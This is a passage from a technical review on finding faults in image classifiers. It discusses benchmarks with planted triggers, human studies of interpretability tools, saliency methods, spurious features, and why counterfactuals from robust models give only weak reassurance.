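| Small picture pasted into the photograph | Smiley face, "bullfrog" | 1 in 3,000 | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole photograph | Elephant skin, "ice cream" | 1 in 3,000 | 82–100% |
| Everyday object already in the photograph | Fork, "cicada" | About 1 in 1,500 | 31–43% |

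The case of the everyday objects is most like those of the angler and the shark cage, because the objects were already in the photographs and only the labels changed.

Casper and colleagues then tested nine tools that generate or select pictures to show what triggers a class. They divided 1,000 people into ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the pictures from one tool, and the tenth saw the pictures from all nine. For each fault, the participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Even with the best tools, people identified the trigger no more than half the time, and no tool was successful on the style triggers. The group that saw all the pictures did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

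None of the nine tools used an adversarially trained classifier. Two of the best are versions of "robust feature-level adversaries", but "robust" here describes the generated patches, which still work after resizing and other changes. The results therefore do not measure how well RATIO's counterfactuals would reveal a planted fault. They do show how hard the task is for people, even when they have a list of options and know that something is wrong. Casper and colleagues add that real faults may be harder to find, because planted triggers tend to create unusually strong associations. They also caution that the results may depend on the survey design and the 12 faults they chose.

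They also tested 16 methods that highlight the important parts of a picture, using photographs that contained the pasted trigger. Most struggled to beat a simple edge detector at marking the trigger. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture and measures the effect, did so consistently. Plain input gradients were slightly better than the edge detector on average. The networks were ordinary ones, and gradients of robust networks might have done better, as they did in the tests by Shah and colleagues with digits and patches.

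A follow-up contest invited new tools for the same benchmark. In *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report a new record but conclude that it "remains challenging" to help people diagnose planted faults reliably. The third-place method, *TextCAVs* (2024), uses CLIP to describe in words what a classifier responds to. Its designers used it to identify all four of the contest's secret triggers. This is promising for a tool that needs neither a robust classifier nor generated pictures, but four faults are too few to estimate a success rate.

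Users often don't know what kind of fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this situation by training classifiers on partly artificial data with planted spurious signals. They tested highlighted regions, scores for human concepts, and lists of influential training examples. All three kinds of explanation were ineffective when the user did not know the signal in advance, especially for signals such as a blurred background. Highlighted regions could also suggest that a classifier relied on a spurious signal when it did not.

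*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on the same problem, and is more optimistic that some can detect unknown signals. Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactuals, but the false alarms they found are a reason to check any fault that a counterfactual suggests, as Boreiko and colleagues did with the watermark.

### Why a clean counterfactual is weak reassurance

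Even a large search can miss obvious faults. An earlier search of ImageNet, which produced the Salient ImageNet dataset, also used a robust ResNet-50 and reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes. That is nearly twice as many as Neuhaus and colleagues found, partly because its criteria were looser. But it missed the bird feeder, the graffiti on freight cars and the plants around koalas. Neuhaus and colleagues tested the network it had used and found that it relied on all three. The earlier search had examined the five most influential neurons for each class, and for "hummingbird" these responded to similar photographs.

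The later search probably missed some harmful features too, beyond the 322 it found. People saw only ten directions per class, chosen from the 128 with the most variance, so they could easily have missed a feature that appears in few training photographs. The second labeller checked only the directions that the first had marked, and so could remove false alarms but not add faults the first had overlooked.

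A single counterfactual reveals less than these searches because it mostly shows the easiest way to raise a score. Suppose a classifier's "fish" score responds half as strongly to the pixels that would form an angler as to those that would form a fish. With an l2 budget, the counterfactual changes the angler's pixels half as much as the fish's. With an l1.5 budget it changes them a quarter as much, and as the budget approaches l1 the angler disappears, even though the classifier is the same. Boreiko and colleagues could see the watermark text, the cages and the human fingers with l1.5 and l2 budgets but not with l1. The l1 pictures also had many artefacts, so the concentration of changes on the pixels that most affect the score may be only part of the reason.

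The starting picture and the target class also matter. Someone who changed the coral reef only into a tiger shark or a hammerhead would not have seen a cage.

A counterfactual that shows no spurious feature is only weak evidence that its class has none. As a rough calculation, suppose that 233 of 1,000 classes have a harmful spurious feature, as in the search by Neuhaus and colleagues, and that a counterfactual for an affected class shows the feature one time in five. One counterfactual without the feature then lowers the chance that the class is affected only from 23% to 20%. Ten would lower it to 3% if each had an independent chance of showing the feature. But counterfactuals from the same classifier with the same budget are far from independent. If the feature doesn't appear at that budget, generating more counterfactuals adds no evidence.

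More varied counterfactuals would help find a classifier's faults. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) notes that several current methods can produce different counterfactuals for the same picture only by rerunning the search with another random seed. It also argues that a good counterfactual should change only a few features so that people can understand it. Changing few features makes each picture clearer, but it also makes a second, weaker feature more likely to stay hidden. A method that first adds the fish's scales and then has to raise the score another way would be more likely to add the angler.

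Researchers also need to show failed counterfactuals. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) shows 16 randomly chosen portraits with both attempts of every method, and a coloured frame marks whether each attempt changed the classifier's answer. Readers can then judge how typical the good examples are, but they can't tell whether the classifier has faults that none of the pictures show.

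### Faults that robust training removes

Counterfactuals from a robust classifier may not reveal a fault in the deployed classifier, because robust training can remove that fault from the robust one. Ilyas and colleagues showed that ordinary networks rely on patterns that people cannot see. Adversarial training suppresses many of these patterns, some of which could be serious faults.

Neuhaus and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that worked poorly at new hospitals because it had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose it did so from a faint texture left by each hospital's scanner. A robust classifier trained on the same X-rays would probably ignore the texture, and its counterfactuals might show only signs of disease. A doctor who saw them would have no reason to suspect that the original detector relied on anything else.

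The evidence that faults transfer between classifiers covers only transfer from robust networks to ordinary ones. Neuhaus and colleagues started from features of a robust network and found that ordinary networks shared many of them. Their method could not start from an ordinary network's hidden features, because the resulting images would have been noise. Casper and colleagues also chose visible triggers, because they wanted to test tools meant for people.

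One way to avoid the problem is to test the deployed classifier directly on real pictures. Casper and colleagues developed SNAFUE, one of the best tools in their survey, to do this. It generates patches that fool the classifier, finds natural photographs to which the classifier responds similarly, and pastes them into other pictures to see whether they cause the same mistake. On an ordinary network, it found that adding a cat to a photograph of a photocopier can make the network answer "printer". SNAFUE needs no robust network to find faults that people can recognise, but it would not find the scanner texture. Testing the pneumonia detector on X-rays from hospitals outside its training data would show that it had a fault, even if no picture could show what the fault was.
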